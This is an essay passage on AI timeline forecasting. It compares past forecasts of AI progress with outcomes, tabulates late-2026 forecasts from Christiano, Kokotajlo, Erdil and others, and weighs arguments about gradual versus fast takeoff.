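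A correct forecast of fast progress is weak evidence for a discontinuity. It is stronger evidence if the forecaster gave a reason to expect a jump and said what people would see beforehand. Yudkowsky's 16% forecast for the Olympiad met neither condition, because he offered it as a rough guess about how soon AI would do something difficult.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In the largest recent check of this kind, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. What they expected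 in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

The superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. Todd calculates that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. His own forecasts also underestimated progress, although people had accused him of believing company hype. In March 2025 he thought the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, but it reached 94% by September.

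Errors in the original test explain part of that last miss. A score of 32% meant solving nearly half of the problems without errors, so Todd's forecast was too low by a factor of about two rather than three.

Eighteen months is also a short period, and progress happened to speed up during it, so the results favour whoever was most optimistic at the start. Someone who had said every year since 1960 that AGI was a year away would have been wrong each time, but would still have scored well against the superforecasters over this period. Unlike that person, company leaders can see unreleased models and decide what to build next, which gives them an advantage in forecasting.

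Even in this period, at least one forecast overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario on the things they could measure, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, rather than through 2027.

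Naam, who argued in 2014 that the singularity was further away than it appeared, finds a much larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The forecasts are of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Those based on standard tests were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high for both.

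Those ratios mean less if the length of task AI can complete is growing quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At Kokotajlo's spring estimate of one doubling every four months, AI would close that gap in 20 months and the larger one in 27. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap was growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's own figure rose much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, closing the gap will take far longer than 20 months. Naam and Todd could then both be right, since models can beat nearly every forecast on tests and revenue while still struggling with long, messy projects.

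### Where forecasters stood at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project revises its dates every few months. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by a new Claude model, decided that such an AI would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, not three. With the task length AI can handle doubling every four months, that decision alone brings the date forward by about half a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the dates barely moved in August. METR's report on Anthropic then prompted a much larger change.

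Several other people gave forecasts that month. Christiano spoke to Patel in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and Kokotajlo met Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Mowshowitz reviewed the new dates in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Most of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

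| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than the best human AI researchers probably arrives in 2027; 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | More than 50% for an intelligence explosion, with AI better than any human expert, before 2029 |
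| Erdil | 10–20% for the same event; median date for full automation 2040 |
| Mowshowitz | Slightly under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project used several methods in November, and most of them pointed to 2027. Lifland and colleagues got a date between July and September 2027 by assuming that AI's research judgement would keep improving at its recent rate. They got mid-2028 by extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. When they kept only the runs of their larger model that matched METR's estimate for November, the median date moved earlier, to February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a slower pace in May as well made the date later again, because November's figure then looked less like part of a steep rise.

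Several of these methods depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He also said much of the change came late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

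### Has Christiano changed his mind about jumps?

Christiano was for years the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, and his explanation for giving a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year suggests that he hasn't abandoned that view. He told Patel that AI companies are automating their own research, which could rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of the work that goes into the next model. He described the same feedback loop in 2021, and it doesn't require a missing ingredient or a strange prototype. Mowshowitz says in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that, except for its timing, the picture is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have given in 2016.

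Christiano was talking about how companies and governments would cope when he said there was "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". He had just said that they would probably need to slow the process down, which he thinks would be difficult because somebody could steal the models or the methods in the meantime. Progress without any sudden jump could still cause such a crisis if it were fast enough.

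His new dates make it less certain that the takeoff would be slow by his old test, which requires the world economy to double over four years before it first doubles in one. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, no such four-year doubling will have happened beforehand. The takeoff could still count as slow if factories and robots took several years to multiply afterwards, but not if they multiplied almost at once, even if AI itself had improved continuously. Christiano said in 2021 that an upheaval on the largest scale by 2025 would mean his forecast had rested on false assumptions.

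### Agreeing on the direction

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what happens when AI does the research but the supply of computers and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably speed up a great deal, and that weaknesses such as slow learning from experience will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would produce many large improvements before it faded.

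Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities of an explosion are not very far apart. Erdil's is 20%, or odds of one to four, and Kokotajlo's range starts at 50%, or even odds. Evidence that was four times as likely if an explosion was coming as if it wasn't would therefore move someone from Erdil's position to the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. Direct evidence about AI research with a fixed supply of computers might be that strong. Higher test scores probably wouldn't be, since both men expect scores to keep rising.

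Williams offers a useful way to describe such disagreements by dividing what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim predicts a direction of change as well as its speed and scale, so a person can accept the direction but doubt the speed or scale. Many sceptics now take this position, including the people Cotra describes who expect AGI soon but no takeoff after it.

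Someone who accepts only the direction of Erdil's forecasts still has to plan for large changes. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, but he expects full automation to take another thirteen years.
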